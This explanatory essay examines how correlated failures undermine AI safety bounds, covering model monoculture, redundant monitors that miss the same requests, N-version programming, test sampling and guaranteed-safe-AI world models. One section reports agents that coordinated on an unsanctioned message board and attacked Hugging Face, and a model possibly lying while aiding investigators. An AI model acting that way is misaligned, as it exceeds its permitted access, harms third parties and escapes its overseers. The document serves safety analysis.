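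The low excess correlation on Helm may therefore mean that its models are nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are so alike that their shared weaknesses make some questions look hard. The Hugging Face data are clearer, because models there formed groups that matched their developers and model families better than their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among these models.

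This dispute matters more for preventing an overload than for predicting one. If three assistants give the same bad advice, the line fails whether they learned it from the same data or the symptom was hard to judge. But adding a fourth assistant trained on different data is much more likely to help if the shared data caused the error.

### When does training another model help?

Suppose three banks train lending models on the same records, and one model rejects a qualified applicant. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that whether the applicant has a better chance with the other two depends on where the error comes from.

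Training usually involves random choices, such as the model's starting values. If most of these choices lead to the right decision about the applicant, training again on the same records with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods whose predictions rarely change from one dataset to another when the random choices stay the same.

For example, suppose one run of such a method is wrong about an applicant with probability 5%, and its prediction differs between two datasets in at most 0.01% of cases. Then, for at least 99% of datasets, the probability that three runs on the same dataset are all wrong is at most about 0.13%. Three runs on independent datasets would all be wrong with probability 0.0125%.

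Retraining does not help if the records contain nobody like the applicant. Suppose the applicant belongs to a group that makes up one in 1,000 people. A random set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing nobody from it, so all three models may reject the applicant for the same reason. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 takes about 6,900 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this need for more data.

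The stable methods need large datasets, so it is usually more efficient to give each bank separate records. These theorems concern yes-or-no classifiers. Firms that adapt the same pre-trained language model share much more than one dataset, and Cohen and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Do people adopt the models' errors?

Spiro used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to test whether human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts. For 179 questions that were open before and after the release, he compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after the start of February 2023.

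The community's forecasts tended to move towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth as more information came in. After allowing for this, Spiro estimates that the community moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts. The 95% interval runs from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the data are compatible with no influence.

This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, the test would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the community forecast is a median, which changes little if only a few people copy a model. The second forecast came only about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people could have developed a habit of using it.

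Spiro also compared the community's errors with the models' errors across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, the two were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87. He suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, but this apparent reversal may be due to chance, since there were only five subject areas and one of them had just six later questions.

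Studies of writing give more direct evidence that AI can make people's work more alike. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported that stories were more similar to one another when their writers had received ideas from a language model. The same year, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became more alike when people wrote them with a model tuned on human feedback, but not with an untuned one. Most of the effect came from the tuned model's text, while the parts that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

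In finance, similar decisions can move prices. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. The warning describes a possible mechanism but does not measure how similar firms' decisions have become.

Using many agents within a firm doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes an investment process with 44 AI agents. Twenty-one of them build portfolios by different methods, then criticise and vote on one another's proposals. One of the 21 looks for a portfolio as different as possible from the rest.

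This variety offers some protection against a flaw in any one method. But a single agent first assesses the state of the economy, and the agents that forecast returns all start from its assessment. An error in that assessment can affect every portfolio that uses those forecasts, but not a portfolio that gives each asset the same weight. If many funds used similar processes, they might all sell the same assets after the same misjudgement.

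### Ten agents worth 1.4 forecasters

When AI agents make the decisions themselves, there is no human judgement to correct the errors they share. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which ten agents, all using the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

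The market chose the right answer 68% of the time, no better than the 70% that one agent achieved alone. Markets with up to 40 agents did no better. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of agents would be equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the kind of response people prefer. They argue that it concentrates a model's answers on a few favoured responses, so that separate copies more often give the same one. To test this, they compared versions of the same model from before and after the stage:

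| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | What ten agents are worth, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.7 and 1.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.9 and 1.3 |

Preference optimisation clearly increased the correlation, but even before it was applied, ten agents were worth fewer than two independent ones. Shared training text and question difficulty probably explain much of the remaining correlation. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may produce more shared errors than most tasks.

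Some remedies reduced the correlation a little. Across four families of small models, agents from different families had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for agents on the same model. At 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents. Giving agents on one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Making the model's answers more random also lowered the correlation, but high randomness settings made the answers less accurate.

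### The Hugging Face incident

The agents in that experiment influenced one another only through the market price. Agents that can exchange messages may depend on one another much more. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test, intending them to work in isolation. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

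Suppose tests of isolated agents had shown that each would join such an attack with probability 1% (an invented figure). Among 1,200 independent agents, about 12 would join, with a standard deviation of 3.4. A group of 700 would be about 200 standard deviations above the average. The tests could be accurate for isolated agents and still be useless for predicting what agents do once they can communicate.

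Besides the message board, the agents shared a developer and a test environment. Many had also received impossible tasks, which gave them a similar reason to look for a way to cheat. Waymo's cars, by comparison, overloaded their remote operators during the San Francisco blackout without coordinating.

Some agents also had far more influence than others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work that originated with that agent, directly or through other agents.

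The incident does not show how much of this behaviour came from using the same model. The test included several OpenAI models, and different models could have behaved similarly because of their shared situation and the messages. The figure of 700 in 1,200 is also not a general rate at which agents join attacks, because most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the researchers in the investigation relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because they did not have time to read all the records themselves. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected it.

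Shared errors can mislead a reviewer even without deception. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the marking model.

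## Where do AI safety bounds assume independence, and what fails when it does not hold?

AI safety bounds can assume independence between the people in a world model, between redundant safeguards, and between the tests a system has passed. If the assumption is false, the real failure rate can be a thousand times the permitted rate, even though the calculation is correct. A system can also create dependence after its release, for example by giving everyone the same advice at once.

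### A valid proof about the wrong city

The emergency line's specification allows more than 20,000 calls on at most one day in a million, and the line easily meets it in a world model where residents call independently. But if the real city has a blackout on one day in 1,000, as in the common-shock example, the line fails 1,000 times as often as the specification permits.

Checking the proof again will not reveal the problem, because the proof is still valid for its model. Correcting the calling probability does not help either. People in the blackout city call on 1.029% of days, and an auditor who put that figure into the model would still get a bound of about 10^(−1,600).

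The independence assumption is also easy to overlook, because a modeller may never write it down. A model assumes independence if it leaves out every variable that affects several residents at once, such as a power cut.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI excludes such a model because it requires the world model to cover all potential effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification, and to overstate them where feasible. But the verifier cannot check whether the world model meets this requirement. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis for a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), assigns teams of people to audit the models.

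Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that identifying what one can assume about a system's environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering the system. They consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

Using several world models helps only if at least one of them includes the shock. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to use a probability distribution over models. Suppose the auditors are 99% confident in the independent city and give the blackout city the remaining 1%. The overall probability of an overload is then 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the specified limit. To meet the specification, they would need to be at least 99.9% confident that the blackout city is wrong.

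### Two monitors that miss the same requests

Engineers sometimes multiply failure rates when a system has more than one safeguard. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². They suggest this rule could apply to a car that detects objects with different kinds of sensor, or to a group of different models that screen for malicious requests.

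Suppose two monitors each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same request one time in a million. But if a shared weakness makes both monitors miss the same requests, and it accounts for a tenth of each monitor's misses, then both miss about one dangerous request in 10,000.

| Share of each monitor's misses that come from a shared weakness | Dangerous requests that both miss |
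|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

Adding a third monitor barely helps if it has the same weakness as the first two. If each monitor misses one request in 1,000 and the misses are independent, all three miss the same request only once in a billion requests. But if a tenth of each monitor's misses are common to all three, one request in 10,000 still gets through.

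If two monitors share a tenth of their misses, the correlation between their errors is about 0.1. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between small language models from different families. At that level, two monitors would both miss about one request in 2,500, although real monitors may share fewer errors.

Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying failure rates simplistic and see no feasible way to validate the independence it assumes. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that two monitors both miss the same dangerous request at most once in a million would require testing them on three million dangerous requests without a joint miss. A developer who can run that test does not need to assume independence, because the test measures the joint failure rate directly.

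Butler and Finelli similarly argue, in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs. They also argue that subjective arguments are too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom.

Smaller tests can still reveal dependence. If the monitors share a tenth of their misses, a test of 100,000 dangerous requests will produce about ten joint misses, compared with an expected 0.1 if the misses were independent.

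Bloomfield and Rushby also see no strong reason to expect independence, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a driverless taxi. Probably no developer's test set included such a case. Safeguards can also depend on the same information. If a car's planner and its safety checker share a picture of the surroundings that leaves out a pedestrian, the checker will approve a route through the pedestrian.

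They still recommend using different components together, but for another reason. Nuclear plants usually have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that intervenes if the plant starts to leave its safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a very high standard. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns less frequent. The safety argument rests on the shutdown system, so it doesn't require multiplying the three systems' failure rates.

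### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Software engineers were arguing about the independence assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The best-known test of whether such programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

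Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and required each program to pass 200 random test cases. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

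Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two programs' failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

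Some students had made the same mistake. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not quite true when a computer rounds its numbers. But programs with different faults also failed together, sometimes because of errors in unrelated parts of the code.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a small problem, casual programming and inadequate testing. They conjectured that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair was identical.

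*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, by Knight and Leveson, answers that their critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. The critics' 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since rejected the assumption of independent failures for programs developed by a method similar to the critics'.

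The reply is convincing on independence, although all these experiments used small programs and the programmers were mostly students. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied and did not claim that voting is useless. In their data, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and three programs voting together failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, three voting together would have failed on only about one.

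### Programs written by AI

AI has made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. Forty-eight programs, written in three programming languages, passed the first 200 tests. At least two of them failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

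Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But one program had 10,469 failures, 56% of the total for single programs, and the others outvoted it on nearly all of those inputs.

Of all possible groups of three programs, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The groups that did fail averaged 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting therefore tended to remove either all failures or almost none of those caused by the common mistake.

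Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the improvement from voting among programs with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved only 43–44% of the expected improvement. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was 27% for groups of three and 24% for groups of five. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.

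Failures coincided more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Testing safeguards on ordinary inputs can therefore make them look more independent than they will be in unusual conditions, when they matter most. Most of the 12 models were small or outdated by 2026, so the exact percentages may not apply to the strongest models.

### A million clean sessions

Suppose a chatbot completes a million test sessions without giving a dangerous answer. If the sessions are independent, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million.

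Now suppose the sessions form 1,000 groups of 1,000, and the sessions in each group all succeed or fail together. This could happen if each group uses one prompt, and the prompt alone determines whether the answer is dangerous. The test then contains only 1,000 independent observations, so it can only support a bound of three in 1,000. A chatbot that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing. If all million sessions were independent, its chance of passing would be about 10^(−434).

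In the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple describes tests that estimate how often a model behaves unsafely by repeatedly taking random samples of its answers to a finite set of prompts. Sampling more answers improves the estimate for those prompts, but he argues that a clean result gives very little confidence about others. Users can also build a model into software that calls it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than evaluators can test. He would prefer a probabilistic guarantee that holds for every plausible starting condition.

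Driving tests have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. Even if every mile is independent, the test supports that limit with only about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit is three per million miles.

But miles are often not independent. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day covers a million miles in a week. Those miles share one week's weather, one power grid and probably the same software. The record may contain no snow and no blackout like the one that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

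Engineers can conclude more from the fact that a system has operated without failures if they have other reasons to trust it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is only about 50%. If examining the design has already made them 95% confident that it contains no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure. But the method assumes that the future will resemble the past, and Bloomfield and Rushby think most AI components are too poorly understood to justify that initial confidence.

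### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A released model may answer billions of queries, far more than its developer can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that scale from small tests. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if every answer so far has been safe. The riskiest queries often account for much of the danger, so the researchers forecast the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

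They convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They found that the score of the riskiest queries grows by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the riskiest of 100 queries produces a dangerous answer once in nine million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 3,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 16 to 8. The straight line implies that it halves again each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 4 and then 2. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would therefore produce a dangerous answer about once in 55 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in seven.

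Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

They also forecast the probability of at least one dangerous answer among n queries, which they calculate as

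1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The multiplication is reasonable once the queries are known, because a model normally samples its answers to different users separately. It is harder to justify the assumption that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, because real users copy one another. That assumption held by design in the experiments, where a language model generated all the queries for each substance independently from the same instruction.

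When users copy one another's prompts, assuming independence can overstate the risk of any failure while understating the risk of many failures. Suppose 1,000 users each send one prompt, and one prompt in 10,000 reliably produces a dangerous answer. If they choose their prompts independently, the probability of at least one dangerous answer is about 9.5%. If they all send the same randomly chosen prompt, that probability falls to 0.01%, but a failure then produces 1,000 dangerous answers. The expected number of dangerous answers is 0.1 in both cases.

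However, people pass on the prompts that work rather than copying prompts at random. Once someone publishes a successful prompt, thousands of people may use it within a day, and a forecast based on the earlier mix of prompts no longer applies. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can partly correct for differences between test queries and real ones, but not for changes over time.

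### When the system becomes the shared cause

Suppose the AI system that sets the emergency line's staffing also tries to use spare capacity. On some quiet mornings it sends all million residents a message saying that today is a good day to call with minor questions, and 1.5% of them do. Residents still decide independently after reading the message, but 15,000 calls arrive on top of the usual 10,000, and the line fails every time the system sends the message. If it sends the message one day in 100, the failure rate is 10,000 times what the specification allows.

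If the system instead messaged a different tenth of the residents on each of ten days, the same number of people would follow the advice, but about 11,500 calls would arrive each day, and an overload would remain practically impossible.

The records from before the system's release contain no day with such a message. A planner who built the world model from those records would give each resident a 1% chance of calling, whatever the system did. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues can represent the effect of the message, because its world models take the system's actions into account, but someone has to think to include the residents' response. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change after release.

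They raise a similar problem with the million-mile test. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to sharing the road with them, and the test miles would then reflect how drivers behaved before. This aggression could affect every car in the fleet, so the extra risk would not average out over more cars.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that accidents in complex systems often happen even though every component works as intended, because engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. They considered the machine and its direct users but overlooked the wider social setting. AI makes this mistake easier to make, because abilities such as language can involve a system in people's lives more deeply than its designers expect. An analysis of the emergency line that covered only the operators and the telephone equipment would find no fault, because the operators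 answer calls as quickly as planned and the message is accurate when the system sends it.

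## Which safety bounds hold whatever the correlation, and what do they cost?

A safety bound holds whatever the correlation if its proof never multiplies different people's probabilities as if their choices were independent. Such a bound is only slightly looser than one that assumes independence when a specification forbids even one failure, but much looser when it forbids only many failures at once. For example, a planner who knows only the average number of emergency calls cannot rule out an overload on half of all days.

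### What needs no independence

Expected values add even when people's outcomes depend on one another. If each conversation with an AI assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an injury, a billion conversations a year cause 1,000 injuries on average. The average is the same whether 1,000 people are hurt every year or a million are hurt in one year out of every 1,000, so the two are equally safe under a specification that limits only expected harm.

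Markov's inequality, which was also the first step of the Chernoff bound, turns an expected total into a probability. If N is the number of failures, then

Pr(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N] / k

With k = 1, this is the union bound, so the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities.

Suppose 1,000 AI systems each fail with probability one in a million per day:

| Event on a given day | Probability if failures are independent | Limit whatever the correlation |
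|---|---|---|
| At least one system fails | 0.09995% | 0.1% |
| At least ten fail | about 3 × 10^(−37) | 0.01% |
| All 1,000 fail | 10^(−6,000) | 0.0001% |

Independence hardly matters in the first row, because failures this rare almost never coincide. Positive correlation, as when users copy one another's prompts, makes "at least one failure" less likely. In the last row, the result depends almost entirely on independence. Redundant safeguards also rely on it. If two monitors each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, we can guarantee only that they both miss at most one in 1,000, unless we assume something about how their misses are correlated.

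Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy meets its specification over n steps in a world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This holds if ε limits the probability of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If ε limits only the unconditional probability of an error at each step, the errors might never coincide, and the guarantee drops to 1 − nε. With ε at one in a million and 1,000 steps, the two bounds are 99.90005% and 99.9%, so dependence between errors barely changes the guarantee here.

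The size of ε matters much more. A model that leaves out a blackout is wrong on one day in 1,000, and its guarantee for a year is 69.4% by the first formula and 63.5% by the second. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. The guarantee for one week is 99.3%, but 52 weeks carry the same risk as a year unless verifying the system again can reveal that the model is wrong.

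### The price of not knowing the correlation

An overload means "many at once", so the planner needs more than the union bound. Chebyshev's inequality limits deviations in both directions, but only a surplus of calls overloads the line. Cantelli's inequality takes advantage of this. Let V be the variance of the total, let t be a distance above the expected value, and choose any u ≥ 0. Whenever S exceeds its expected value by at least t, the quantity (S − E[S] + u)² is at least (t + u)². By Markov's inequality,

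Pr(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ (V + u²) / (t + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest at u = V/t, where it equals V / (V + t²). If every pair of residents has a correlation of 0.001, V is about 9.9 million, and the limit on the probability of an excess of 10,000 calls is 9.0%.

The next table compares this assumption with others. The last column shows the capacity the planner needs to prove that the line fails on at most one day in a million.

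| What the planner assumes, besides an average of 10,000 calls | Limit on the probability of 20,000 calls or more | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| All residents are independent | e^(−3,914) | about 10,500 |
| Households of four are independent of one another | e^(−50) | about 15,300 |
| The average correlation is 0.001 | 9.0% | 1,000,000 |
| Nothing else | 50% | 1,000,000 |

Allowing any dependence within households raises the required capacity by less than half. But if we know only that the correlation is 0.001, and nothing about its structure, no capacity below one place per resident is enough. With that correlation, everyone in the city could call on the same day about once in 270 years, which is ten times as often as the specification permits.

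The 50% limit can be reached if 20,000 randomly chosen residents call on half of days and nobody calls on the other half. Each resident then calls with probability 1%, as before, and the correlation between any two residents is only about 0.01. The line fails only at 20,001 calls, so the highest possible probability of failure is very slightly below 50%. The earlier example of a city with 20,001 calls on 9% of days reaches the 9% limit.

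Records would quickly rule out a city where nobody calls on half of all days. The rule of three also gives a bound, and it requires independence between days but assumes nothing about the residents. After 3,000 days without an overload, that bound is 500 times lower than Markov's but 1,000 times higher than the specification allows.

### One set of behaviours per person, or one for the whole city?

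Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people by nondeterminism, giving each person a set of possible behaviours, and add in a footnote that each behaviour may involve chance. The verifier must then check that the specification holds for every combination of people's behaviours.

If the behaviours involve no chance, this covers every possible correlation, at the price of a worst case of a million calls.

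When behaviours involve chance, the result depends on how the verifier combines them. Suppose the model allows each resident any calling probability between 0.5% and 1.5%. If the verifier picks one probability per resident and then treats the calls as independent, the worst case is that every resident has a probability of 1.5%. The expected total is then 15,000, and the Chernoff bound on the probability of 20,000 or more calls is still about 10^(−333).

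This model covers a warm day that raises everyone's probability of calling to 1.5% at once. It does not cover the city with a blackout on one day in 1,000, even though each resident there calls on 1.029% of days, well inside the range.

The alternative is a set of *joint* behaviours, each a probability distribution over what the whole city does. Suppose the set contains every distribution that gives each resident an overall probability of calling between 0.5% and 1.5%. It then includes the blackout city, the morning lottery and a city where 20,000 random residents call on 75% of days. The lowest upper limit that holds across this set for the chance of at least 20,000 residents calling is 75%. If residents with the same ranges called independently, the limit would be 10^(−333).

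The formal definition in the appendix of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper allows the joint version, because its world model returns a set of distributions over states of the whole world. But a modeller who follows the footnote and writes one set per human could easily end up with the other version.

A set between these extremes is more useful. Suppose anything can happen on at most one day in ten million, and on all other days residents call independently with probabilities up to 1.5%. The limit is then one in ten million plus a negligible amount, so the line meets its specification. By the rule of three, justifying the figure of one in ten million from records alone would take about 82,000 years of clean records, so the modeller would have to justify it from knowledge of what could make many people call at once.

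### Averages that settle within a range

Imprecise probability is the general theory of such sets. *A study of imprecise Markov chains* (2014) builds it on lower and upper expectations, which can be read as bounds on an expected value. For the probability that a resident calls, these bounds might be 0.5% and 1.5%. The upper probability of an event is one minus the lower probability that it does not happen. If the lower and upper expectations are always equal, the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

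In this theory's laws of large numbers, the average need not settle on a single value. *General laws of large numbers under sublinear expectations* (2011) proves a weak law that, as the population grows, the average almost certainly falls between the lower and upper expectations, give or take any fixed margin, however small. *Strong laws of large numbers for sub-linear expectations* (2010) covers strong laws, in which the average may never converge, but every value it keeps returning to lies within that range. So a planner who knows only that calling probabilities lie between 0.5% and 1.5% could expect between 5,000 and 15,000 calls, give or take a small error, provided the conditions of these laws hold.

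Independence is often one of those conditions. *A strong law of large numbers for capacities* concerns capacities, which resemble probabilities but need not add up to one. For example, the capacity might be 0.5% for a resident calling and 98.5% for not calling, leaving 1% assigned to neither. The theorem assumes pairwise independence, and it becomes an ordinary strong law when the capacities do add up to one. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024), an overview, lists several other such laws, including one for quantities without fixed limits. These theorems relax the need to know the exact probability.

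Chains allow some dependence. In the row of residents, each person's choice depends only on the choice of the person before. Suppose each resident calls with a probability between 40% and 60% if the person before called, and with a probability of 0.5% otherwise. In a long enough row, the share who call ends up between 0.83% and 1.23%. The dependence still has to fade along the row, so the model doesn't cover a blackout that reaches everyone.

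### Are worst-case guarantees empty?

A model may have to be so cautious to be right about people that nothing useful can be proved from it. Nora Ammann, a contributor to the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, answers this and other objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One commenter under her post calls it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can avoid being empty. Another asks how anyone would construct such an approximation for human psychology.

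Ammann replies that a sound model may leave a lot open, as long as everything it does claim is true. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without predicting the exact temperature. In her example from biology, researchers could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body. They could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. The guarantee would be useful, but the test is cautious enough that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

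For the emergency line, the equivalent would be a ceiling on daily calls that is both true and affordable. If the planner could show that no event makes more than 15,000 people call in a day, the present capacity of 20,000 would be safe whatever the correlation. If the lowest ceiling anyone can defend is 300,000, the guarantee requires 15 times that capacity. The critics are right that limits such as 50% or 75% are too high to help a planner.

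Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless modellers can reliably abstract from those actions using something like the law of large numbers. She considers electrical grids and supply chains a good fit. But electricity demand also combines the behaviour of many people, and a heatwave can raise it in millions of homes at once. Modellers therefore have to include such shared causes in a grid model before they can rely on the abstraction.

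In May 2026 Ammann, now the director of the ARIA programme, published a second version of Dalrymple's thesis. It retains both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which does not. It also includes imprecise-probability models among the kinds of system the programme aims to verify. But the programme's initial focus is cybersecurity, where proofs often do not require predicting people. If software is proven never to reveal a password for any input, that guarantee holds whether a million users choose their inputs independently, copy one another or coordinate an attack.

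Such proofs have had some success outside the laboratory. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attempts to hack real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of these components was seL4, the core of an operating system. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics or national economies, the new thesis suggests that verifiers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still assume that residents act independently and leave out the blackout.

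### How much rests on the world model?

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that the framework moves the safety problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into asking directly which threats matter and why they would or would not cause harm.

Dickson makes a related argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), using the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Dickson expects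 guarantees about the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations of it over short periods. He also thinks most of the serious AI threats involve environments, including human minds, that nobody can model precisely.

A commenter on Dickson's post objects that it treats the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues as if it were a more extreme proposal. Their examples include narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

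Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the general criticism and give three replies. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI is most dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that ability would suggest that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

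The last reply is the weakest. An AI needs accurate predictions only for the plan it chooses, and it can choose one whose results are easy to predict, while a guarantee also has to cover everything else that might happen.

The argument about explicit assumptions is stronger, but independence can enter a model because the modeller left out a variable. An auditor could expose this assumption by asking which single events could change many people's behaviour, how many people each event would affect, and where the model represents it. The smaller the failure probability a developer claims, the more the claim depends on the answers. These questions are close to the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends, and the two approaches are compatible.

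### Keeping failures apart

A developer can also reduce the number of failures that coincide, most simply by staggering updates. Suppose a faulty update makes the city's shared AI assistant tell all its users to call, which adds 12,000 calls and overloads the line. If the developer first gives the update to 5% of users, only 600 extra calls arrive. Ordinary drift in the daily total could hide an increase of that size, but the developer could detect it by comparing users with and without the update, because a heatwave or a blackout affects both groups.

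In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers at nearly the same time, and about 8.5 million crashed. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes and later promised to release such updates in stages. A first stage of 1% would have limited the crashes to about 85,000 computers, if the company had noticed the fault before the next stage. Staggering updates also delays urgent security fixes for most customers.

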